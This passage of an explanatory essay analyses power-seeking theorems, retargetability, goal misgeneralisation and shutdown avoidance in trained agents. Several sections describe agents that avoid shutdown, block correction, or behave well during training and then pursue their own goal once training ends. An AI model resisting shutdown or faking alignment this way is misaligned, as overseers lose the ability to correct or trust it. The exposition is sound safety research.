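Going right helps only if the message arrives while the assistant is in the hall, because one step later the assistant is in B or C and can't leave. If the message never comes, the result is the same as for the fixed policy above. In general, the POWER term approaches zero as the expected arrival of the message gets later, provided γ is below 1.

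An agent with a fixed policy can still take new instructions. Its table can have an entry for each combination of place and message, so that in the hall it enters B if the message is "B is best" and C if the message is "C is best". The programmer writes these entries only once. The derivation does not cover this agent, because the places it visits depend on the reward function. So even when a policy is fixed, it matters whether the agent's actions depend on the goal. A language model with frozen weights, for example, has a fixed policy but can take a goal from its prompt.

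The entries for the waiting period can also be fixed. If the chance p of learning the goal is the same at every step, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli show that an unchanging policy is optimal until the message arrives. It maximises a reward that gives weight 1 − p to the mean reward of the current state and weight p to the average optimal value from there. A programmer can calculate this policy in advance and install it as a table that keeps the agent ready for goals she has not chosen yet.

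The agent must respond correctly to its instructions, not just respond to them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines goal revelation as how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. It is zero if behaviour ignores the goal, but it can reach its maximum even when every goal leads to the wrong outcome. Suppose the agent in the hall enters C when told that B is best, and B when told that C is best. An observer who knows about the mix-up can infer the instruction perfectly from its behaviour. But the agent always gets the lower of two rewards, which averages 1/3, compared with 1/2 for an agent that ignores instructions and 2/3 for one that follows them.

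In the game, the time of the message does not depend on what the assistant does. Real agents may be able to affect it, and Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent that maximises its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it, or wander too far away for them to reach it. POWER doesn't measure whether anyone can redirect the agent. If the agent could lock the hall behind it so that no message gets in, the hall would still have POWER 2/3, since both doors still open, but nobody could redirect the agent.

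### When gaining POWER is a detour

A state with more POWER is better for the average goal, but the action that leads there may be unlikely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where an agent can go north to a state with POWER 3/4 or north-east to one with POWER 2/3, and going north is optimal with probability only 1/3.

These numbers come from a layout in which north-east is the hall, which has doors to B and C, and north is a lounge, where the agent can stay forever or move on to the hall. Rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ is very close to 1. From the lounge, the agent can end up in the lounge, B or C, and the best of three draws averages 3/4. From the hall, it can only choose between B and C, so the average is 2/3.

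The lounge has the highest of the three rewards in a third of cases, and then going north is optimal. In the other two-thirds, B or C is best. The agent can reach either of them by both routes, but going directly to the hall is one step shorter, so the agent spends that step in the best state instead of the lounge and does slightly better. Optimality probability measures how often a route is best, so this small advantage counts as much as a large one. POWER averages how well the agent can do, so it reflects the large gains in the cases where the lounge is best.

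If many programmers each drew a reward function and installed an optimal policy for it, two-thirds of their agents would therefore take the action that seeks less POWER. A designer who planned to announce the goal after the first step would send the agent north, because it could still choose among all three. So a designer who can redirect an agent later can prefer a different first move from one who installs a fixed policy.

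### Empowerment

An older measure, empowerment, rests on the same kind of assumption but does not involve goals. It is the most information that an agent's actions could carry about what its sensors will register a given number of steps later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that in a deterministic world this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. With logarithms to base 2, an agent in the hall has 1 bit of empowerment over one step, since it can reach B or C. In A it has none. From the start, it has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, over two steps.

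These numbers are the same for the agent with the two-entry table. Its actual behaviour carries no information, because it goes right and enters B every time, but empowerment is a maximum over all possible ways of acting. Salge and colleagues explain that the calculation assumes a controller that is free to act regardless of its actual strategy. It measures how the agent could affect the world, which may be quite different from what the agent does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise describe the maximising behaviour as a way to score the state, not a model of what anyone will do.

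They compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham called individual power, which drops this assumption. It takes the probability that a person would attain each candidate goal if they were pursuing it, given a model of how they really behave. It then raises these probabilities to a power of at least 1, adds them up and takes the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure for humans whom a robot assists, but the arithmetic also works for the agent at the start. If the goals are to reach A, B or C, an agent that takes the right route for each scores log₂ 3, the same as its empowerment. The agent with the table reaches B whatever the goal is, so it scores log₂ 1, which is 0.

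Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment for other reasons. Empowerment requires someone to pick a number of steps, and in one of their examples the result depends on whether that number is odd or even. It can also miss differences in control. Suppose an agent takes two steps and can reach either of two states at each one. In one environment the first state determines the second, while in another the agent can choose them independently. Its empowerment is always 1 bit in both, although it has more control in the second environment, where its POWER is higher. The version of empowerment that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use avoids this problem because it counts whole trajectories, of which there are two in the first environment and four in the second. But it can still be high because of influence over things that are irrelevant to all the candidate goals.

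Salge and colleagues also consider whether living things maximise empowerment. The weaker version of this hypothesis is that organisms act as if empowerment drove them, and a stronger version is that they actually compute it. Salge and colleagues propose only the weaker version for biology, and note that the stronger one is easy to check for artificial agents. The agent with the table moves to a state with more empowerment and more POWER than the alternative, but the two entries in its table compute neither quantity.

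## Retargetability as a property of training, and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy

The theorems on optimal policies don't settle whether trained agents, which are seldom optimal, also tend to go right. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a weaker condition, which is roughly that changing the goal reliably changes the outcome.

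### Decisions that depend on a parameter

They describe a decision procedure by a function p(X | θ), the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter can be a reward function or anything else that someone can set and permute. In the small environment, let p(left | θ) be the probability of ending up in A, and p(right | θ) the probability of ending up in B or C. A parameter favours whichever side is more probable under it.

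A procedure is simply retargetable from left to right if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ,

if p(left | θ) > p(right | θ), then p(left | φ·θ) < p(right | φ·θ),

where φ·θ is the parameter after the permutation. When the procedure selects an optimal policy, swapping the rewards of A and B does this, so the earlier theorem is a special case. As before, it follows that at least as many parameters in every orbit favour right as favour left.

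One permutation guarantees no more than an even split. For a larger majority, Turner and Tadepalli use n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ, which they can choose separately for each orbit. The procedure is multiply retargetable if, for every θ in the orbit that favours left:

1. each of φ₁·θ, …, φₙ·θ favours right;
2. each of them belongs to the set of parameters under consideration;
3. none of them coincides with a parameter that a different one of the n permutations produces, from θ or from any other parameter that favours left.

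Their Theorem 3.6 states that every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour right as favour left. To prove it, suppose m parameters in an orbit favour left. Each of the n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ maps them to m different parameters that favour right, because a permutation never maps two parameters to the same one. Condition 3 ensures that these n groups don't overlap, so at least n × m parameters in the orbit favour right.

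With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, written in the order A, B, C, the assignments (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5) favour left. Swapping A and B in these gives two of the four assignments that favour right, and swapping A and C gives the other two, (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). The theorem therefore guarantees the four-to-two majority for right, whereas the single swap guaranteed only two against two. Turner and colleagues had left open whether more alternatives always mean a larger majority. This theorem shows that they do when the alternatives contain more copies of the original option. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once.

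Condition 3 is necessary. Suppose a procedure goes left for (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), and right for the other three assignments. Either swap turns every assignment that leads left into one that leads right, but both swaps produce the same three assignments. Left and right therefore tie at three assignments each, even though two permutations work.

### Which procedures qualify

The next table gives the probability of going right for four procedures that Turner and Tadepalli consider. The first picks the outcome with the highest reward, and the second picks the one with the lowest. The third, called Boltzmann-rational, picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. The fourth, a satisficer, picks at random among the outcomes with a reward of at least 3.

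| A | B | C | Highest | Lowest | Boltzmann | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **0.67** | **0.67** | **0.67** | **0.67** |

An agent that picks the worst outcome goes right as often as one that picks the best. The satisficer favours right in two rows and neither side in the other four, which is enough for the theorem because it never favours left. The averages are equal because all four procedures choose by reward alone, regardless of which state has which reward. Each of the three states therefore gets a third of the choices over the whole orbit.

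Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of result for any procedure that depends only on the expected rewards of its options, provided that the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. Having more options isn't enough. Suppose the rewards are 10, 8 and 0, and the doors in the hall are faulty, so that each leads to its own state with probability 0.7 and to the other door's state with probability 0.3. The agent still has two options on the right and one on the left. But if A has 8, the best it can expect on the right is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so left is optimal whenever A has 10 or 8, which is four of the six assignments.

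Two other procedures ignore the parameter. One picks A, B or C at random, so it goes right with probability 2/3 whatever θ is. No parameter favours left, so the condition is trivially met and the procedure counts as retargetable. The other, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", always picks A. Every parameter favours left and no permutation changes that, so it isn't retargetable.

They also analyse a simple learner that finds out the rewards of five actions by trying them. It explores with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. After T trials it returns a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. The rewards never vary, so the learner needs to try the best action only once. It ends up with this action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ, which is 99.4% for ε = 0.2 and T = 100. Swapping the reward of one action, moving down,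 with that of any other almost always redirects the learner, so at least four times as many parameters lead it to one of the other four actions as lead it to move down.

This majority has nothing to do with power. If every first action except moving down killed the agent, the learner would still favour the fatal actions for most assignments of rewards to actions. To draw a conclusion about power, one has to consider where the actions lead and show that the agent can reach the larger set of outcomes only by staying alive or keeping its options open. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions alone less worrying, but less useful in practice.

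### The process and its product

During training, the learner's parameter can direct it to any of the five actions, but the policy it returns can take only one. If that action is moving down, the policy is identical to the stubborn rule, so a retargetable process can produce a policy that isn't retargetable.

Under "Terminology", Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as "a property of the policy training process" and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. The training process takes a parameter θ and returns a probability distribution over policies, because training usually involves chance. Each policy, together with the environment and the starting state, gives a distribution over trajectories. Averaging over the policies gives P(X | θ), the probability that training with θ leads to a trajectory in X. Retargetability depends on how these probabilities differ between values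 of θ. A trained policy seeks power if its actions lead to states with high POWER.

The retargetable "decision-makers" in Turner and Tadepalli's title are therefore training processes, and the policies they produce do the power-seeking. "Tend to" refers to the range of parameters. The theorem requires only that permuting the rewards changes which policies training produces. A trained policy doesn't have to represent its reward function or try to maximise it, and Turner and Tadepalli note that capable training algorithms may not produce policies that do.

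Suppose that each training run with a particular θ starts from different random weights, so that nine runs out of ten produce a table that always goes right and the tenth produces one that always goes left. Then P(right | θ) is 0.9, even though none of the resulting agents has a 0.9 chance of going right. P(right | θ) would also be 0.9 if training always produced the same agent, and that agent went right with probability 0.9.

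Even if most parameters favour going right, most trained agents may not go right either. A parameter counts as favouring right if training is more likely to produce an agent that goes right than one that goes left, however small the margin. Suppose that training always produces an agent that goes left when A has the highest reward, but produces one that goes right in only 51% of runs when B or C has it. The theorem applies with n = 2, since four of the six reward assignments favour right and two favour left. But if all six assignments are equally common, only 4 × 0.51 / 6 = 34% of the agents go right. The procedures in the table avoid this problem because they treat all states alike, which training a neural network would not do if turning left were easier to learn.

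*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* therefore covers many more procedures than the original theorem, but it is still not a result about individual agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, also interprets it as a result about orbits of objectives and not about any fixed agent.

The theorem concerns what the selected agents do, so it comes closer to Bostrom's prediction that many agents will pursue power than a claim about the usefulness of power does. But its "many agents" are the products of many parameters, and it sets no lower limit on how much power they seek. Thorstad holds that the argument about existential risk requires agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He lists this theorem among the extensions of the original theorem, and he expects many of his criticisms of the original to apply to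 the extensions too.

### Getting out of the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. Rewards are sparse, so a learning algorithm can try many actions without scoring a point. The first room contains a key, which the player needs in order to leave. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether agents trained with different reward functions tend to leave this room.

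The paper's argument starts with an ideal agent that maximises the reward of whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. An agent that leaves the room can reach far more screens than one that stays, with other rooms, items and scores. If the screens that require leaving outnumber the rest by a factor of at least n, where n is a whole number, the maximiser is n-retargetable. The main text gives a semi-formal argument for this, and an appendix gives a proof that also covers agents that leave the room and come back. The premise that far more screens require leaving is a judgement about the game, since nobody counted them.

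Designers don't usually choose a separate reward for every possible screen, so in a second version the reward function has just four parameters, the values of each key, sword, torch and amulet that the player holds at the end. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with only a sword, a torch or an amulet. Swapping the key's value with that of each other item gives three permutations, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that an exact maximiser leaves under at least three times as many parameter settings as it stays.

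The argument is looser for actual learning algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network), published in 2015, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring. In published experiments it scored zero in this game, so it never obtained the key. Turner and Tadepalli infer that under their own reward functions DQN would receive zero at every step, whatever the four numbers were, because only items bring a reward and DQN never reaches one. It would therefore learn the same behaviour under every permutation of the numbers and never leave the room. They ran no experiments of their own, so the inference depends on DQN exploring as badly as it did in the published ones.

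DQN therefore behaves like the stubborn rule in this game. Its agents stay in the room because a reward that the algorithm never encounters can't affect what it learns, not because of anything about their goals.

Go-Explore, published in 2021, is an algorithm that explores well even when rewards are sparse and remembers how to return to what it has found. Turner and Tadepalli argue that swapping the values of the items should therefore redirect it from the key to something outside the room. They say only that it is "probably" good at exploring with these rewards and "seems" highly retargetable, and they don't prove or test either claim.

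They support this with a sketch about an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where the four item values are positive and different. If the trained agent stays in the first room, they argue, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values will make the agent leave to get the sword. But they also list "sword and key" among the inventories available to an agent that leaves. Having both items is worth more than having the key alone for any positive values, so an algorithm that found the best inventory would always leave, and the condition would hold trivially, as it does for the random rule. The swap makes a difference only for an algorithm that settles for a single item.

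The restriction to positive values also excludes the case where all four numbers are zero. Permuting zeros changes nothing, and agents trained without any reward tend to stay in the room. Because the definition applies to every parameter in the set, including this one case would make the algorithm non-retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms become more retargetable as they improve, since a useful algorithm can train agents for many different tasks. In 2022, they wrote that existing agents were harmless because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. If they are right, the safe behaviour of agents trained by a weak algorithm is little evidence that a stronger algorithm would produce safe agents from the same reward functions.

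### After the policy is fixed

Once the programmer has installed a table and deleted the reward function, permuting the rewards has no effect on the agent, so its p(right | θ) is the same for every θ.

An agent whose table leads to A is the stubborn rule, so it isn't retargetable from left to right. An agent whose table leads to B or C never favours left, so it satisfies the definition vacuously for any n. The theorem then implies that this agent goes right for most parameters, which is already clear from the table. None of these agents changes course when θ changes, and the definition distinguishes them only by which way they go. The agent that goes to B still counts as power-seeking, whether or not anyone can retarget it.

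A disagreement in the comments on markov (2023), in *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, was about where the parameter θ belongs. A commenter called CarolusRenniusVitellius argued that an agent is what results from one fixed θ. Changing θ means training another agent, so the theorem shows only that selecting from a whole ensemble will yield agents that seek power. Jannes Elstner, who had written an explanation of the theorem, replied that θ belongs to the training procedure, not the agent, so the theorem never compares different agents. Both positions imply that changing θ requires another round of training. CarolusRenniusVitellius also mentioned the alternative of treating θ as an input that can change while the agent stays the same. The agent with the two-entry table has no such input, but many deployed systems do.

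### The prompt as the parameter

Suppose a language model with frozen weights controls the agent, and each run begins with a prompt that states the payoffs of A, B and C. The model goes to the state with the highest payoff, so swapping two numbers in the prompt can change where the agent goes. If we count the prompt as part of the system, the system can't be retargeted. But if we count only the model as the system and treat the prompt as θ, the system is 2-retargetable, just like the procedure that picks the highest reward. The theorem then applies to a single deployed model, which goes right for at least twice as many of the permuted prompts as it goes left.

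The swaps still work if the model doesn't always go to the state with the highest payoff. Suppose it goes there with probability 0.8 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. Then it goes left with probability 0.8 when A has the highest payoff, and right with probability 0.9 when B or C does.

To apply the theorem to a real system, someone would first have to specify a set of prompts and explain what permuting one of them means. This is simple for a list of payoffs but hard for a request such as "plan my holiday", which doesn't assign numbers to outcomes. They would also have to identify two sets of outcomes and show that the agent can reach the larger set only by keeping or gaining power. Finally, they would have to find permutations that meet all three conditions for every prompt that makes the smaller set more likely. Turner and Tadepalli say they don't see how to apply their theorem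 to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

The requirement that the permutations work for every prompt is demanding. Suppose A is shutdown and the model has learned to accept it unless A's payoff is 0. Of the six ways to assign payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, the model goes left in four. No permutation can satisfy the definition here, because the theorem would then guarantee that the model goes right in at least as many cases as it goes left. The model still responds to the numbers in its prompt, so a model can follow instructions without being retargetable in the sense the theorem requires.

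Even for a retargetable model, the theorem weights all permuted prompts equally, however often people use each one. If nine out of ten users send a prompt in which A has the highest payoff, a model that always follows the payoffs will go left nine times out of ten.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes a prompting experiment that doesn't test for retargetability. The researchers added a short suffix to prompts about situations such as avoiding monitoring. One suffix was meant to encourage power-seeking responses, and the other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. A second model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each response proposed or endorsed such behaviour. The researchers then compared the two suffixes to measure how far an instruction about power-seeking can raise or lower the rate of such responses. To test for retargetability,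 they would have to leave power out of the instruction, permute which outcomes it rewards, and record which outcomes the agent brings about. The parameter could also be a goal that the network acquired in training, and *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) adapts the same definitions to that case.

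## What happens when a trained agent meets a new situation or faces retraining

A programmer who fills in a table by hand can look up what the agent will do in any situation the table covers, but if she trains a neural network, she sees only what it does in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind ask what such an agent is likely to do in new situations, particularly whether it will shut down when it has a choice. The earlier theorems vary the reward function the programmer supplies, whereas Krakovna and Kramar hold it constant and vary the goal the agent might have learned from it.

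### Different goals, same training record

The states divide into those the agent visits in training and those it doesn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is the best one in every visited state. These reward functions can give the unvisited states any values.

Suppose the agent trains in all five states of the small environment, with γ = 0.9, and learns to go right and enter B. Someone then puts it in the lobby of an unfamiliar building. It can switch itself off, enter a workshop and stay there, or go through a passage to a garden and stay there. The table shows two goals it might have learned. Both assign 0 to the start, the hall, the lobby, the passage and the garden.

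| | A | B | C | Off | Workshop | Choice in training | Choice in the lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goal | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | right, then B | switch off |
| Second goal | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | right, then B | workshop |

Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, when the agent arrives there. Under the first goal, shutdown is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent would collect the workshop's reward at every step, and these steps have a total weight of 10, so the workshop is worth 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. Under the second goal, shutdown is worth 0.045 and the workshop is worth 9.

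Once training has stopped, the agent's weights and its input determine what it will do in the lobby, or with what probability. The programmer can't predict this from the training rewards, because an agent with either goal would have earned the same ones. To find out, she could put a copy of the agent in a replica of the lobby, or try to work out from the weights what the network computes.

Researchers have seen agents diverge from their designers' intentions in this way. In the video game CoinRun, an agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. The training was therefore compatible with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though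 the feedback in training was correct. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) uses this competence to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from other failures to generalise, in which a model acts at random or fails completely. Thorstad describes an agent that had learned to open chests with keys but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful, and another that had learned to harvest trees where there were many of them and went on to deforest new environments.

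### Swapping the reward for shutdown

To show that most training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar look for recurrent states, which the agent can reach from the new situation and then keep returning to. For a recurrent state x, let V be the discounted number of visits the agent makes to x if it heads there and keeps returning, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for the workshop and 9 for the garden, which is one step further away.

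Their Proposition 3 says that if shutdown is optimal for some goal and V is greater than 1, swapping the rewards of shutdown and x makes shutdown suboptimal. The proof is short. Leave out the factor γ, which applies to both sides, and the case in which both rewards are 0. Since shutdown is optimal, one visit to it must be worth at least as much as V visits to x:

r(Off) ≥ V × r(x)

With V above 1 and no negative rewards, r(Off) must be greater than r(x). After the swap, the agent can earn V × r(Off) by going to x, but only r(x) by shutting down. Swapping Off and the workshop turns the first goal in the table into the second.

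Whether the condition on V holds depends on the discount rate, γ. If γ is 0.4, V for the garden is 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 0.67. Suppose Off has reward 1, the garden has 0.9, and the other new states have 0. Shutdown is then worth 1 and the garden 0.6. Swapping the rewards of Off and the garden still leaves shutdown worth more, at 0.9 against 0.67. The swap is certain to make the agent avoid shutdown only if γ is above 1/2. For a state ten steps away where the agent can stay, γ has to be above about 0.82. For any recurrent state, V grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

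This fits Ngo and colleagues' informal point that survival helps an agent fetch coffee only for as long as the errand takes. They worry more about goals that span much longer periods.

By Theorem 2, if n reachable recurrent states have a V above 1, there are n swaps, each of which moves the high reward from shutdown to a different state. The agent's choice is then multiply retargetable away from shutdown, in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, so at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. In the new building, n is 2, so the theorem guarantees at least two-thirds. The agent avoids shutdown in 9 of the 12 ways to distribute the first goal's rewards of 1, 0.05, 0 and 0 over Off, the workshop, the passage and the garden.

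### Conditions that favour staying on

Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, and this choice matters a great deal. In the small environment, the agent collected A's reward forever, even when A stood for shutdown. If Off worked like that, its visits would have a weight of 10, one more than the garden's. With rewards of 1 for Off, 0.95 for the garden and 0 for the rest, shutdown would win by 10 to 8.55 before the swap and by 9.5 to 9 after it. Counting the reward once means that nothing after shutdown adds to the score. That is reasonable if the goal is to collect coins, but less so if the goal is for a wall to be blue, since the wall keeps its colour when the agent is off.

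Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, so an agent can never earn less than zero by staying on. Suppose instead that the rewards are −3 for Off, −1 each for the workshop and the garden, and 0 for the passage. The agent shuts down, because −3 is better than a total of −10 in the workshop or −9 in the garden. Swapping the rewards for Off and the workshop gives it even more reason to shut down.

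Another assumption is that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The argument also needs something like the reverse, that the agent couldn't have reached the new situation from the training states by itself. Krakovna and Kramar say that permuting the rewards of unvisited states keeps a goal in the training-compatible set, because the rewards received in training stay the same. But suppose an unlocked door had led from the hall to the workshop. Under the second goal, the workshop would have been as good as B. With a reward of 2 in the workshop, entering B would no longer have been the best action, so that goal would not have been compatible with the agent's training. The claim holds if one compares only courses of action within the training states, or if, as in the example, someone has to carry the agent to the new building.

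### From counting goals to predicting an agent

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects one goal at random from the set, with each equally likely. This lets them treat n/(n + 1), the proportion of possible goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown, as the probability that this particular agent will do so. They list this among their simplifying assumptions and leave it to future work to find out how likely these are to hold.

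Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that every training-compatible goal is equally likely. He imagines coming across an unattended albino snake. You could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children, but the number of options hardly affects the chance that you'll walk away, because you've learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. If the assumption were true, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing albino ones. Thorstad says that leading AI systems instead learn to represent features such as theft and respond to those features in new situations.

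CoinRun supports him on this point. A goal from the training-compatible set can reward any place in the altered levels. If there were ten such levels with twenty places each, and the best place in each were random, the end of the level would be best in all ten about once in ten trillion draws. But the agent consistently ran to the end, because it had learned something that carried over from the old levels. The assumption therefore assigns almost no probability to the paper's own example.

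But the same example shows that an agent may carry over the wrong feature. Thorstad expects such misgeneralisation to become rarer as systems grow more capable and learn from a broader range of environments. He points out that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he chose although it was far from the best model, it rejected the idea. However, an explanation in a conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do in the game, since the two may depend on different parts of what it has learned. It is better evidence that the model has the relevant concepts, which is all Thorstad needs to show that the model can make some sense of a new situation.

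His objection can be put in terms of the theorem. Suppose an agent must give similar rewards to states with similar features, and its training included other off switches, all with low rewards. A goal that gives the new switch a low reward is then compatible with training, but the goal produced by swapping that reward with the workshop's high one may not be. If the swapped goal falls outside the set, Turner and Tadepalli's second condition fails and the theorem no longer applies. If training had instead rewarded the agent for using off switches, every remaining goal might favour shutdown in the lobby. Thorstad concedes that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but the theorem doesn't address whether it does.

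The conclusion can hold even if the draw isn't perfectly even. If training is k times as likely to produce any given goal that favours shutdown as any given goal that avoids it, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is still at least n/(n + k). This lower bound falls to one-half at k = 2 in the new building, but only at k = 1,000 with a thousand suitable recurrent states. Allowing for an uneven draw doesn't help if similar states must have similar rewards, because many of the counted goals are then impossible, not just less likely. Thorstad also cites shutdown experiments in which clearer instructions made language models resist less. If each new wording led to an independent draw, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

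### What a reward does to a network

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training gives the agent a goal, meaning internal representations of the outcomes it favours and disfavours. They treat this as equivalent to learning a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. The proof relies only on the weaker assumption that the agent's behaviour in the new situation is optimal for some reward function in the set.

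Taken that way, however, the assumption rules out almost nothing. A reward function that gives 0 to every new state makes all behaviour there equally good, so whatever the agent does after someone puts it in the lobby is optimal for some training-compatible goal. The theorem's predictions then come entirely from the random draw. To rule out any behaviour, the assumption has to be about what training puts into the network.

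The usual methods for training such networks don't store the reward function in the weights. In a simple case, a policy goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is its only weight. A basic policy-gradient method tries an action, then adds to w the reward times the slope of the logarithm of that action's probability, which is 1 − p for going right. If w starts at 0, p is 0.5. When the agent goes right and receives a reward of 1, w rises to 0.5 and p to 0.62. Going right again for the same reward raises p to 0.71. The reward affects the size of each change, but the policy doesn't receive it as an input and keeps only the larger w.

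Turner (2022) uses this kind of reasoning in *Reward is not the optimization target* to argue that we shouldn't expect trained agents to want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For instance, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would prefer the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. An agent doesn't need to represent reward explicitly to meet this definition.

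In training, the agent gets reward when it eats pizza, so "get reward" and "eat pizza" are both compatible with its training. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in a new situation, such as a CoinRun level where the coin is no longer at the end. Turner claims that training tends not to produce the goal of getting reward, which is another reason to doubt that all compatible goals are equally likely. He doesn't deny that a trained network may have goals, but an agent that has come to like pizza, or corners where it has often found pizza, need not maximise any sum of discounted rewards.

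In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. This excludes PlaNet, which plans with learned models and has predicted reward as its literal optimisation target. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption about learned goals is therefore easier to accept for planners like PlaNet than for a network trained as described above. But a planner's reward model may still be accurate in training and wrong in a new building.

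### When behaviour feeds back into training

So far, training has ended before the agent reaches the lobby. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents with such a cut-off, which optimise only their actions once deployed, from continual learners such as humans, in whom feedback still shapes what they aim for. (The agent with the two-entry table doesn't optimise even its actions.) Developers can also choose an arrangement in between, such as freezing the weights for a month and then training the next version on records of what the current one did. The policy is fixed while it runs, but it can influence its successor through its actions.

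This can happen when the agent's behaviour determines which of its mistakes are revealed. Suppose the programmer raises the reward of C from 0.2 to 2 and retrains the agent every night on the states it visited that day. The agent goes to the hall and enters B, as before. This habit keeps it from seeing C, so the nightly training does not correct the habit, even though nothing in the agent aims to preserve it.

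Retraining can also favour policies that change the conditions under which developers score them. Krueger and colleagues described an early version of this problem in 2020 as a hidden incentive for distributional shift, meaning a change in the situations that a system encounters. For example, a developer might compare two versions of a program that recommends videos. The first earns 10 points a day. The second earns 9 on its first day, but narrows its users' tastes, which makes them easier to please, and earns 12 on every later day. If the developer tests both versions on new users every day, the first scores higher, with 10 points a day against 9, and the developer keeps it. If each version has the same users for ten days, the second scores higher, with 117 points against 100, and the developer keeps that one instead.

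Neither version needs to plan or to know that there will be another round. If the developer includes the users' tastes in the state, the second version is the better policy over ten days, and she selects it for the same reason that the earlier programmer selected the path through the hall. The longer test rewards effects that the shorter one does not. Similarly, if versions that are harder to replace run for longer and collect more points, a developer who compares total points will favour them.

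Ngo and colleagues consider a different agent, which deliberately influences its own training and has a goal its trainers didn't intend. If it plans over a long enough horizon, it does what the trainers reward until training ends, so that they don't modify it, and then acts on its own goal. Suppose training lasts ten rounds, and each round in which the agent acts on its own goal is worth 1 to it, with later rounds discounted by a factor of γ per round. If it acts on its goal in the first round, the trainers correct it and it gets 1 in total. If it waits, it gets 1 in every round from the eleventh onwards, which is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) in total. Waiting is better when γ is above about 0.84. For example, waiting is worth about 3.5 when γ = 0.9, but less than 0.1 when γ = 0.7.

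This plan requires much more of the agent than the recommendation example does. The agent has to know that it is in training, foresee that the trainers would change it, and care about what happens after training ends. Its training record is perfect, so the trainers can't use its rewards to distinguish it from an agent that has the goal they wanted, and the training-compatible set includes both.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

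The agent that waits also assumes that it should protect its present goal from change, which Bostrom counted among the convergent instrumental aims. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

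In one of Southan and colleagues' examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. In a critic's simplified version, the job takes two days, and Marian knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she stops because she no longer wants the wall to be blue. Southan and colleagues would say she was never means-irrational, because she worked towards the goal for as long as she had it.

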